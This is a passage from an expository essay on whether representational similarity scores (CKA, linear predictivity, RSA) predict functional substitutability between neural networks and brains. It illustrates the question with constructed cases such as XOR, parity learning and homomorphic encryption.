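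The substitution fails because the stitching layer receives only s, and brightness carries no information about animals. The receiver's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and neither more training nor a nonlinear stitching layer can raise it. Stitching in the opposite direction would work perfectly if the donor's readout sorted photographs into bright and dark.

CKA can stay high even when the missing label is less faint than this. If the label's variance is v times the shared unit's, CKA is 1/√(1 + v²), because the formula squares the variances. The donor can therefore lack a label with 14% of the shared unit's variance at a CKA of 0.99, and one with 33% at a CKA of 0.95. Even if the missing label varies as much as brightness, CKA only falls to 0.71.

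### A low score with an exact substitution

In the second case, the receiver has ten independent units with a variance of 1. The donor has the same ten, but with the activity of the first multiplied by 10. YᵀX then has one 10 and nine 1s on its diagonal, and XᵀX has one 100 and nine 1s, so

CKA = (10² + 9) / (√(100² + 9) × √10) ≈ 0.34.

A stitching layer that divides the first unit by 10 and leaves the others alone reproduces the receiver's activity exactly, so the output of every readout is unchanged on every task. With 1,000 units and a factor of 100 instead of 10, the stitch is still exact, but CKA is about 0.03.

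| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.34 |
| Receiver's variance explained, using a rotation and uniform scaling | 99% | 33% |
| Receiver's variance explained, using any linear map | 99% | 100% |
| Receiver's accuracy with the best stitching layer | 50%, down from 100% | Unchanged |

No CKA cut-off could classify both pairs correctly, because the pair with the higher score is the one that fails. Linear predictivity improves on CKA only in the second case.

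The second case assumes that the activity has no noise. A stitch in the opposite direction has to multiply the first unit's activity by 10. If that activity were noisy, the stitch would multiply the noise too, and the substituted signal would be less reliable than the one it replaced.

### The same function with different hidden activity

The second case is one example of a freedom that Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe for a whole class of networks. Their networks have two layers and are linear. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is the same for every input, because

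(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

However, the hidden activity has changed from h to Qh. In the second case, Q multiplies one unit's activity by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10.

The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. Suppose a network receives two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a variance of 1, and has to output x₁. One network could do this with a single hidden unit equal to x₁. Another could have two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + 5x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and a readout that computes h₁ − 5h₂. The second network also outputs x₁, but the irrelevant input accounts for 26/27 of the total variance in its hidden layer.

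If the simple network is the donor and the roundabout one is the receiver, a stitching layer can map x₁ to the pattern (x₁, 0). The readout then returns x₁ − 5 × 0 = x₁, which is correct. But the donor explains less than 4% of the receiver's variance, and CKA is about 0.04. Linear predictivity can therefore also be very low even when substitution works perfectly.

Braun and colleagues characterise every set of weights that minimises the training error, however it was found. They ask whether the training data determine the hidden layer's table of similarities between stimuli. The representation is task-agnostic if the table depends on which of these sets of weights the network has, and task-specific if every solution of a given type has the same table. Even when the table is the same, the patterns themselves can still differ by a rotation.

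| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Task-agnostic |
| Least-squares | The combined map W₂W₁ | Task-agnostic |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity and W₂ | Task-specific |
| Minimum weight-norm | W₁ and W₂ | Task-specific |

In one demonstration, a network learned where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. Braun and colleagues found weights that gave the right answers while the items' hidden patterns, plotted together, formed the shape of an elephant. None of the structure in the similarity table came from the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden patterns. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the table reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs.

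In these linear networks, stitching between two solutions of the same task always works, however much their hidden layers differ. The stitching layer can compute the donor's answer and then produce a hidden pattern that makes the receiver give the same answer. Success may therefore show only that the stitching layer passed on the donor's answer, as with the colour and shape networks.

### The linear-predictivity simulation

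Braun and colleagues also tested what linear predictivity measures in these networks. Their simulated networks had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and learned from four examples. They let each network's weights change at random among solutions of one type, so that its hidden activity kept changing while it still solved its task. At each step, they used regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, both for pairs that computed the same function and for pairs that computed different ones.

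Scores were only slightly higher, on average, for pairs with the same function, and the type of solution mattered more. When the functions differed, least-squares networks were the best predictors, followed by minimum representation-norm and then minimum weight-norm networks. When the functions were the same, the worst scores came from predicting a task-agnostic network from a task-specific one, because task-agnostic hidden layers carry both relevant and irrelevant inputs, and the irrelevant ones can't be predicted from a network that has dropped them.

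The simulation was too small for its exact scores to mean much, because it had more hidden units than examples and no held-out inputs. But the explanation doesn't depend on the small sample. If a linear network's hidden layer preserves all its inputs, a linear map can recover those inputs and compute any other linear network's hidden activity from them.

Braun and colleagues rightly conclude that high linear predictivity doesn't necessarily mean that two networks do the same thing, but this doesn't show that correlation and substitution disagree. If a linear map from the donor's activity reproduces the receiver's activity exactly, the same map works as a stitching layer, and the receiver performs normally. The two systems therefore pass both tests, even if the donor's own readout computes something else.

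RSA was less stable than linear predictivity. Its scores varied unpredictably as the weights drifted when either network was task-agnostic, even if both networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but were below 1 when one network minimised its weights and the other minimised its hidden activity.

### Noise in the input and noise in the weights

Since representations can vary this freely, we need to explain why different systems so often end up with similar ones. The need to generalise is not enough to explain it in two-layer linear networks, because Braun and colleagues prove that these networks can achieve the lowest possible error on a second dataset with task-agnostic representations.

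Requiring robustness to noisy inputs doesn't remove the freedom to choose Q either. Adding noise ξ to the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, and the product W₂W₁ is the same for every Q. Both networks in the two-input example multiply x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 0, so input noise changes their outputs equally.

Noise in the weights is different, because it acts on each layer separately. If random errors Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ are added to the weights, the output becomes

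(W₂ + Ξ₂)(W₁ + Ξ₁)x.

Expanding this gives two error terms that depend on the solution. W₂Ξ₁x grows with the readout weights, and Ξ₂W₁x grows with the hidden activity. When the noise in the two layers is scaled so that both terms count equally, the expected extra loss is proportional to

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant,

where H contains the hidden activity for all the training inputs. Multiplying a hidden unit by c and dividing its readout weight by c changes its share of this sum from 1 + 1 to c² + 1/c². For c = 10, the share rises from 2 to just over 100. In the two-input example, it is 2 for the simple network and 27 + 26 = 53 for the roundabout one. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions reach the lowest value, and these are task-specific.

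Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and models may have similar representations partly because both are under pressure to tolerate errors in their connections. They present this as a bias that some systems may have, not as a general law. To infer shared function from shared geometry, a researcher would need separate evidence that the systems have this bias.

The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks, though nobody has fully described it there. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then changed its weights so that the hidden activity for 1,024 of the training images, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

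They also altered the network in ways that preserve its output exactly, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing connections, or duplicating each unit and halving the outgoing weights. Without noise, the altered networks were as accurate on new digits as the original. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks deteriorated faster than the original, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

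Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) show in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* that ordinary training can also produce these differences. They trained linear networks on the same task from random starting weights of different sizes. All the networks learned the task, but whether their similarity tables were alike depended on the size of the starting weights. With very wide networks trained on two different tasks, small starting weights led to different tables and large ones to similar tables. An RSA score may therefore partly reflect a setting that the modeller chose for convenience.

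### Features that matter equally but vary unequally

The first case matters in practice only if trained networks give important features unequal shares of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that they often do. Their main evidence comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, in which small networks learned to report two features of a string of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether four other bits contained an odd number of ones.

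The networks computed both features perfectly for new strings. Both features had the same role in the last hidden layer, where each determined one yes-or-no output. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature only about 5%.

We can use these figures for a rough comparison with the first case. Suppose a donor's activity matches this layer's, except that it contains no information about the hard feature. If the two features lie along perpendicular directions, the CKA between donor and receiver is at least 0.995. The receiver's output would still be perfect for the easy feature, but no better than chance for the hard one.

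The researchers confirmed that the low-variance activity affects behaviour. For each feature, they calculated the average difference between the hidden patterns with and without the feature, then shifted the patterns by adding or subtracting a multiple of it. They could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature for every string without changing any answer about the easy one, unless the intervention was extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected if the hard feature's two values lie closer together.

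A second intervention came even closer to the first constructed case. The researchers kept only the few directions along which the hidden activity varied most. With two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a feature like the hard one from its bits in several ways, each of which produces different activity in the hidden layer. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all activity related to its four bits, the gap disappeared. Common features also accounted for more variance than rare ones, even when the networks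 output both perfectly.

The bias isn't universal. In one experiment, image networks learned to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour was the easiest to learn and dominated the later layers of ordinary convolutional networks. Shape dominated in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, even though these networks also learned colour first. Some combinations of training settings gave the harder feature a slight advantage. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features always vary most.

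This affects comparisons between systems. Lampinen and colleagues found that, by RSA, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks that computed only the easy one, and looked very different from those that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs more than they resembled one another.

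This last result is a problem for brain research, which often judges how well a model predicts a person's brain by how well another person's brain predicts it. In the experiment, the networks with easy features would have exceeded such a standard, even though they couldn't do the hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a model might predict a person's brain as well as other people's brains do and still lack computations that all of those people share.

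Whether brains have the same imbalance is an open question. They learn by different rules from models and under different pressures, such as the need to save energy, and Lampinen and colleagues call their suggestion about brains speculative. There is more direct evidence that a high similarity score on neural data can miss something important. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) optimised artificial data to resemble five neural datasets and measured how high a similarity score had to be before a decoder could extract 90% of the task information from the artificial data. This threshold varied widely between similarity measures. For CKA, and for linear regression without held-out data or a penalty on weights, even scores close to 1 didn't guarantee that the artificial data carried the task information.

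### What equal information guarantees

The first case initially seems to contradict Almudévar and Ortega's theorem that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Their theory is based on usable conditional information, I_V(Z_r → Y | Z_d), where Z_d is the donor's representation, Z_r is the receiver's, and Y is the correct answer. This is how much the lowest possible prediction loss falls when predictors that are already given Z_d are also given Z_r.

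For stitching, the permitted predictors are the receiver's frozen readout applied to its own activity, and the same readout applied to the donor's activity through any permitted stitching layer. Almudévar and Ortega show that the quantity is then

I_V(Z_r → Y | Z_d) = max(0, lowest stitched loss − receiver's own loss).

This is the stitching penalty, measured in loss instead of accuracy and set to zero when it would be negative. In the second constructed case it is zero. In the first case, if the readout gives probabilities, the receiver's own loss can be close to zero, but with the best stitch it outputs 50% for every photograph. That gives a loss of one bit, which is all the information in a yes-or-no label whose two answers are equally common.

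Functional similarity requires the quantity to be zero in both directions. To get a practical score, Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's own, do the same for the reverse stitch, and take the lower ratio. They tested this on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. The two ratios often agreed but differed considerably for many pairs.

They also claim that, with ideal readouts and unlimited stitching layers, perfect stitches in both directions mean that neither system has information about the answer that the other lacks. This is true if the receiver makes no errors, but it can be false otherwise. Suppose two systems each identify animals correctly in 90% of photographs and make their mistakes independently. Each can replace the other with no change in average loss. But using both would give better results than using either alone, because the second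 system adds about 0.21 bits of information about the answer. Perfect stitches between imperfect systems therefore show that they perform equally well, but researchers would have to compare their answers photograph by photograph to learn whether they make the same mistakes.

The proof that representational similarity is sufficient doesn't rely on that claim. The theorem requires two representations to contain the same information about the input, so neither can have extra information about an answer that depends only on the input. The first case doesn't meet this condition, because the receiver contains one bit that the donor lacks, which is whether each photograph shows an animal. The case is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows that even a CKA of 0.99995 doesn't establish that two representations contain the same information.

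Two systems can substitute for each other without having similar representations, because a task may need only part of what each represents. If one network represents whether a photograph contains an animal and how bright the photograph is, and another represents whether there is an animal and where it is, each can replace the other in deciding whether there is an animal, but neither can supply the other's extra information. In the second constructed case, by contrast, the two systems contain exactly the same information, and their CKA is low because CKA doesn't allow units to be rescaled separately. Almudévar and Ortega's representational score for this pair is 0.33 if the permitted maps are rotations with uniform scaling, and 1 if they include all linear maps.

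The choice of task matters in a similar way. If two representations contain the same information about an animal's species, they also contain the same information about whether it is a bird or a mammal, but the reverse doesn't follow. As expected, in the experiments on a dataset with 100 categories in 20 groups, stitched networks almost always kept at least as much of their accuracy on the groups as on the categories. Successful stitching on a coarse task is therefore weak evidence that stitching will work on a finer one.

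The experiments also tested what happens when representational similarity is high but not perfect. Many pairs with low similarity stitched well, and as the variance explained approached 100%, so did the share of pairs whose stitched accuracy exceeded 95% of the receiver's own. This is evidence that high scores often go with successful substitution. But the networks in each pair were image classifiers trained on the same dataset, so both had usually learned the labels used to test the stitch. The experiments did not include networks trained on different tasks, or a model and a brain, which are the pairs most likely to behave like the first case.

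### Average readouts and particular decisions

The theorem by Harvey and colleagues links CKA to the average agreement between readouts over random targets, so a score below 1 still gives some information about readouts. In the first case, the donor's readout of a random target follows only the part of the target that varies with brightness. The receiver's readout follows the same part, plus the part that varies with the label, at a hundredth of the strength. The two readouts therefore agree almost perfectly for most targets. If the target is the label, however, the donor's readout is zero and there is no agreement.

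Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which two systems agree most and least. If K_X and K_Y are the systems' suitably normalised similarity tables, these agreements are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X).

The smallest agreement over all possible targets is too pessimistic to serve as the safeguard that CKA lacks. When there are more stimuli than units, some targets cannot be read out from either system, so the smallest agreement is never above zero, even for two identical systems. The worst agreement within a set of tasks that the animal or model actually performs would be more informative, and Harvey and colleagues suggest studying such sets in future work.

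Procrustes distance gives a somewhat stronger guarantee than CKA. When it is small, the average difference between the systems' readouts must also be small, but that average can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the two similarity tables differ along many dimensions. The guarantee still covers only averages, and the first case above has a small Procrustes distance. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) connects stitching to kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, and describes its results as a first step.

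A readout divides the space of activity patterns into regions, one for each answer. If the stitched pattern is closer to the receiver's normal pattern than the nearest boundary is, the answer can't change, whatever the total variance. In the first case, every pattern is 0.1 from the boundary, and the donor's best reconstruction, (s, 0), misses by exactly 0.1, which puts it on the boundary. This error is tiny compared with the variation in brightness, but it is just large enough to erase the label.

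This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-input example, the stitched pattern (x₁, 0) can be far from the receiver's normal pattern (x₁ + 5x₂, x₂), but the whole error lies along a direction in which h₁ − 5h₂ stays constant, so the output doesn't change.

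## How can learning to use a representation disagree with both?

A linear stitch can fail on activity that a receiver with one extra layer would learn to use from a few examples. A receiver can also fail to learn from activity that contains all the information its task requires, or it can need far more examples than we would expect from a high CKA or an exact stitch.

### The product of two bits

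Suppose a donor has two units, a and b. Each is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The receiver has one unit at the cut, whose activity is normally the product ab. The receiver's readout outputs "animal" when that unit is positive. A photograph therefore shows an animal whenever a and b have the same sign. Apart from the choice of labels, this is "exclusive or" (XOR).

Linear CKA is zero. Multiplying ab by a gives b, and multiplying it by b gives a. Both products average zero over the photographs, so every entry of YᵀX is zero. The least-squares linear map depends on the same averages, so it is also zero, and direct matching sends every photograph to the same point. A nonlinear version of CKA can detect the relation, but with the common Gaussian kernel the score never exceeds 0.58.

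Task-loss matching does better, but it can get at most three of the four combinations right. A linear stitch with a constant has the form ua + vb + c. To get both animal combinations right, it needs u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. To get the other two right, it needs u − v + c ≤ 0 and −u + v + c ≤ 0, and adding these gives c ≤ 0. The table shows a stitch that gets three right and a nonlinear rule that gets all four.

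| a | b | Activity the receiver expects | Linear stitch, a + b − 1 | Nonlinear rule, [a + b]₊ + [−a − b]₊ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |

Here [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The most common kind of artificial unit, a ReLU, computes this function, so two such units are enough to compute the rule. The donor produces only four patterns, so one labelled photograph for each pattern is enough to specify the whole rule. Getting all four patterns takes about eight random photographs on average. Training may require many passes over those photographs, but it doesn't require any more photographs.

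The stitch's failure depends partly on the readout. If the receiver's frozen layers output "animal" whenever the unit was far from zero in either direction, the linear stitch a + b would always give the right result. A readout several layers deep may apply a rule like this.

Two receivers can also learn the rule in incompatible ways. One might have a hidden layer containing [a + b]₊ and [−a − b]₊, and the other might have [a − b]₊ and [b − a]₊. Both layers support a perfect readout, but the first responds identically to the two combinations in which the signs differ, and the second responds identically to the two in which they agree. Lampinen and colleagues point out about XOR that no map can fully convert one solution into the other, because each discards something that the other keeps. The CKA between the two layers is only 0.2.

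### The product of many bits

In another case, the donor has 30 units of the same kind, and the receiver takes as input the product of an unknown subset of them. This product is a parity function because it depends only on whether the number of −1s in the subset is even or odd. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) calls parity the classic example of a difficult function. The donor's activity completely determines the product, but someone who knew the values of all but one of the selected units would still have to guess it. CKA is again zero. The best possible linear stitch is right about 60% of the time if the subset has 15 units, and 57% if it has all 30.

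Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on random parities of d-bit inputs. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d units, enough to express any parity. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable time.

The usual training method changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the average error. With d bits there are 2ᵈ possible selections, and the answers for any two of them are uncorrelated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible selections is at most

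G² / 2ᵈ,

where G limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is more than a billion. The gradient is then almost the same whichever selection is correct, so it gives the receiver almost no guidance, whatever the network's design.

This argument draws on a 1998 result by Kearns about algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such an algorithm can learn arbitrary parities only if it uses exponentially many averages or exponentially fine precision. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes two gaps in the result. First, it assumes an adversary can choose the errors in the averages, whereas errors in ordinary training are random. Second, it shows only that every algorithm fails on some selection of bits, so one particular selection,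 such as all the bits, might still be easy to learn.

Shoshani and Shamir close both gaps for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, starting weights drawn from a bell curve, and random noise in each training step. For any fixed product of k bits, they score how well the trained network agrees with it, where a perfect network gets 1. The score almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18) unless the number of units or steps grows exponentially with k. The constants are too loose to explain the failures at 30 bits. With 1,000 hidden units, 10,000 steps, and starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem covers only products of about 1,800 bits or more.

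Different starting weights can reverse the result. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network of this type can learn the product of all d bits in a manageable number of steps if its first-layer weights start as random 1s and −1s. The input to each hidden unit then depends on how many bits differ from their weights. Whether that number is even or odd determines the product, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit, so the product is nearly ready to read out before training begins. This works only if the product includes all or nearly all of the bits.

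### Why another algorithm can succeed

An algorithm that uses individual examples instead of averages can learn any of these products easily. Write each 1 as 0 and each −1 as 1, so that the product becomes a sum in which only odd or even matters. Each example then gives a linear equation about the selection. With three bits, let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the selection and 0 if it isn't. Three examples might give

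s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

The first and last equations together give s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the rule is the product of bits 1 and 3. This method, Gaussian elimination, is how the learner in Whitney and colleagues' 50-bit example could find the rule from about 60 examples. For 30 bits, it needs about 32 random examples on average.

Learning a parity from gradients is possible in principle. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual inputs. Shoshani and Shamir mention contrived networks that learn any parity because their design and starting weights make them carry out Gaussian elimination. It is also less clear how far the lower bounds apply to everyday training, which averages gradients over small batches of examples. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse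 Attention* (2024) describes how many examples this kind of training needs as an open question.

With Gaussian elimination, a single wrong label can spoil the whole solution. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm can handle noisy labels, but it takes only slightly less than exponential time.

A receiver can learn much faster if someone also teaches it the intermediate steps. The product of 30 bits is a chain of 29 two-bit products, each as simple as the XOR case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with sets of pictures that each showed a sloping line. One direction counted as 1 and the other as −1, and the network had to give the product for the whole set. Networks that also received the direction of each line learned quickly. Those that received only the final answer learned much more slowly, and with enough pictures in a set they made no visible progress, even after eight times as many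 training steps.

Similar results hold for transformers that write out their intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that one training update can be enough if training includes the correct steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the product of all the bits when the model writes out the steps, and a much worse one when it doesn't. The measured compatibility of one donor with one receiver can therefore change greatly depending on what the labels contain.

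*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that ordinary training can learn products of a few bits without such help. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that networks can learn a product of k bits among d from roughly d^(k−1) examples. With 1,000 donor units, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a thousand examples for two bits, a million for three and a billion for four. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a long plateau during which performance hardly changes while the network's response to the relevant bits gradually strengthens. A test of learned compatibility that allows little training could stop during this plateau and count a receiver that was about to succeed as a failure.

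### A donor that passes on the raw image

If the donor passes each photograph through unchanged, its activity is the photograph's pixels. Any receiver that can learn to recognise objects in photographs can also learn from this donor, because the two tasks are identical.

The donor also gets the best possible score for total information. As Whitney and colleagues point out, processing can't add information about the answer that the raw data lacked. If researchers set the loss threshold by training a large model on the raw data, the same model can reach that threshold with this donor.

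Correlation and stitching would usually distinguish the donor from a late layer of the receiver. The donor's similarity table mainly reflects the brightness and colour of matching pixels, whereas a late layer groups photographs by category. A linear stitch would work at the receiver's input, where it normally gets pixels, but would usually fail at late layers. However, a stitching layer as complex as the receiver's early layers could copy them and succeed at every cut.

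In the earlier four-input test, the donor's code and the raw input would be identical, so the receiver would need just as many photographs to learn from either. Without comparing the two, the receiver's success might seem to show a shared code. The same problem can arise with brains. Everything the visual cortex receives about a photograph comes through the retina, so a language model trained on enough good recordings of the retina might learn to caption photographs. That wouldn't mean that the retina and the language model represent objects alike.

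### A stitch that takes 1,000 stimuli to find

Suppose researchers record from 1,000 sites in a donor, and the recorded activity is a noiseless, rotated copy of the activity of the receiver's 1,000 units. CKA is 1 and an exact linear stitch exists, but someone still has to find the stitch.

Each receiver unit needs 1,000 weights, and each stimulus gives one equation for them. If X contains the donor's activity, y the unit's activity and w the weights, the equations are Xw = y. With fewer than 1,000 independent stimuli, there are always nonzero vectors z for which Xz = 0, and adding any of them to w leaves the fit perfect. The resulting maps give different predictions for new stimuli. There is a single solution only with 1,000 independent stimuli, for the same reason that Gaussian elimination needs as many independent examples as there are bits. Adding receiver units doesn't raise this number,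 because each stimulus gives one equation for every unit.

Prior assumptions can greatly reduce the number of stimuli needed to learn the map. If the researchers knew that the donor's activity was the receiver's activity in a different order, one stimulus could be enough, because they could match each site to the unit with the same value. If the activity varied along only ten directions, ten stimuli would be enough. But knowing that the map was a rotation would reduce the number only from 1,000 to 999.

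Noise makes the stitching map harder to find. For one participant, Sexton and Love had only slightly more photographs than V1 voxels. Without prior assumptions about the map, that is close to the minimum needed even for noiseless data. If a substitution fails with so few photographs, a working map may still exist that the data were insufficient to find.

These results are almost the reverse of those for XOR, where CKA was zero and no linear stitch worked, but about eight photographs were enough to learn the whole rule. The two photograph counts aren't quite comparable, though, because finding the stitch means recovering the receiver's entire activity. A receiver that had to learn only one easy distinction from the 1,000 sites might need far fewer.

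### Computing on encrypted activity

Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, which is unreadable without a secret key. Normally, someone has to decrypt the ciphertext before computing with the data. With homomorphic encryption, anyone can combine the ciphertexts of x and y into a ciphertext of x + y or xy without the key.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains in *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that addition and multiplication can reproduce every logic gate. For bits that are 0 or 1, "x and y" is xy, "x or y" is x + y − xy, and "not x" is 1 − x. A computer can therefore run any calculation, including a neural network's, on encrypted inputs and produce an encrypted answer.

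A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and co-workers published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, take a random multiple of the key, add a small random even number, and then add the bit. Two encryptions of 1 might be

37 × 1,001 + 8 + 1 = 37,046 and 52 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 52,059.

A ciphertext decrypts to 1 if dividing it by the key leaves an odd remainder, and to 0 if the remainder is even. The sum of the two ciphertexts leaves a remainder of 16, so it decrypts to 0, which is the XOR of 1 and 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 63, so it decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1. The remainders grow with each operation, and decryption can fail once they exceed the key. Full schemes must therefore keep reducing this noise, which takes a lot of computation. Homeland Security Today's *DARPA Launches DPRIVE* describes homomorphic encryption as exceedingly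 impractical on traditional hardware.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how loosely a system's computation can be related to the visible patterns of its activity. If a donor encrypted each photograph and carried out every step of the receiver's calculation on the ciphertext, decrypting any of the donor's layers would give the receiver's activity at that layer.

If the encryption scheme is secure, the donor fails all three tests for anyone without the key. Secure here means that no efficient algorithm can tell encryptions of one message from encryptions of another noticeably better than by guessing, even after seeing many encryptions of known messages. Computing CKA and fitting a linear map are both efficient, so either would break the scheme if it revealed a real relation between the donor's activity and the receiver's. Uncorrected CKA could still be high, as it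 can be for random data. A receiver that learned from labelled examples to recognise animals in the encrypted activity would also break the scheme. With the key, decryption is an exact but nonlinear stitch.

Nobody has proved that such a scheme is secure. Modern schemes rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about structured lattices faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than those in use. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three other papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*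 (2026) also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time.

According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin says the quantum result affects efficient homomorphic schemes such as BFV and CKKS, but not the much slower GSW, which uses unstructured lattices. The example is therefore more reliable with a scheme like GSW.

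### Are trained networks or brains like this?

Brains almost certainly don't encrypt their activity in this way. Secure encryption is random, so two encryptions of the same photograph look unrelated. If a brain region worked like this, its responses to the same photograph would not correlate across showings, and its noise ceiling would be about zero. Responses in the visual cortex are far more reliable. Lampinen and colleagues add that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such practical limits may push brains and models towards simpler and more similar representations.

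Products of many bits are also unlikely to matter much. A network that can't learn a 30-bit product in training won't depend on one, and noise would make the product nearly useless anyway. If each of 30 bits is independently wrong 5% of the time, their product is right only 52% of the time.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that practical tasks must have some property that parities lack, since networks learn practical tasks well. They prove that, under certain conditions, a simplified kind of network has no false minima where training can get stuck. For parity, however, they find a region around the half-learned solution where the error becomes exponentially flatter as the number of bits grows. A general account of which tasks avoid such regions would help predict which donors a receiver can learn from.

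Products of a few bits are more realistic, because ordinary networks do learn them. The hard feature in the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues discuss was the parity of four bits. A donor that represented the four bits separately could supply all the information needed to compute this parity, but a linear stitch might still fail to compute it. The raw-image and 1,000-site cases are more realistic still. The first can arise whenever researchers leave out a baseline, and the second whenever they have few stimuli for many voxels.

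Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the representations of models and brains still correlate so well. The easiest features may dominate the activity of every system, whether or not they matter most to its computations. Alternatively, the systems may face similar limits on what they can learn and compute efficiently. If the first explanation is right, the harder features may not match at all, even when the correlation is high. A high correlation would be better evidence that the systems compute in a similar way if the second is right.

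The table below compares all the constructed cases, including the two from the previous section. The stitching results are for linear maps.

| Constructed case | Correlation | Stitchability | Learned compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor has brightness but lacks a faint animal label | CKA of 0.99995 | Fails, with accuracy at 50% | Impossible, because the label is missing |
| The donor has the receiver's ten units, with one multiplied by 10 | CKA of 0.34 | Exact | Ten independent stimuli determine the map if there is no noise |
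| The donor has two bits and the receiver expects their product | CKA of 0 | At most 75% accuracy | About eight random examples reveal the whole rule |
| The donor has 30 bits and the receiver expects the product of an unknown selection | CKA of 0 | About 60% accuracy at best for 15 selected bits | Ordinary gradient training stays near chance, while Gaussian elimination needs about 32 examples |
| The donor passes on the raw image to a late layer | Usually low | Usually fails | Succeeds with enough data, but saves nothing over the raw-image baseline |
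| The donor's 1,000 sites are a rotated copy of the receiver's units | CKA of 1 | Exact | About 1,000 independent stimuli to find the map without prior assumptions |
| The donor runs the receiver's calculation under secure homomorphic encryption | None, after correction for bias | Fails | No efficient learner succeeds without the key |

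## What must each claim about a model and a brain show?

If a model works the way a brain does, its activity should resemble the brain's. Many studies reason in reverse, inferring from a resemblance that the model works the way the brain does. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) argues that this reversal is a logical fallacy and that the literature does not guard against it.

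### From a correlation to a mechanism

Guest and Martin write P for "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings" and Q for "the model does what humans do". On their reading, many papers rely on the rule P → Q ("if P, then Q") and conclude Q from each new correlation. They doubt that anyone would defend this rule if it were stated openly. The defensible rule is Q → P, but concluding Q from P under that rule is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

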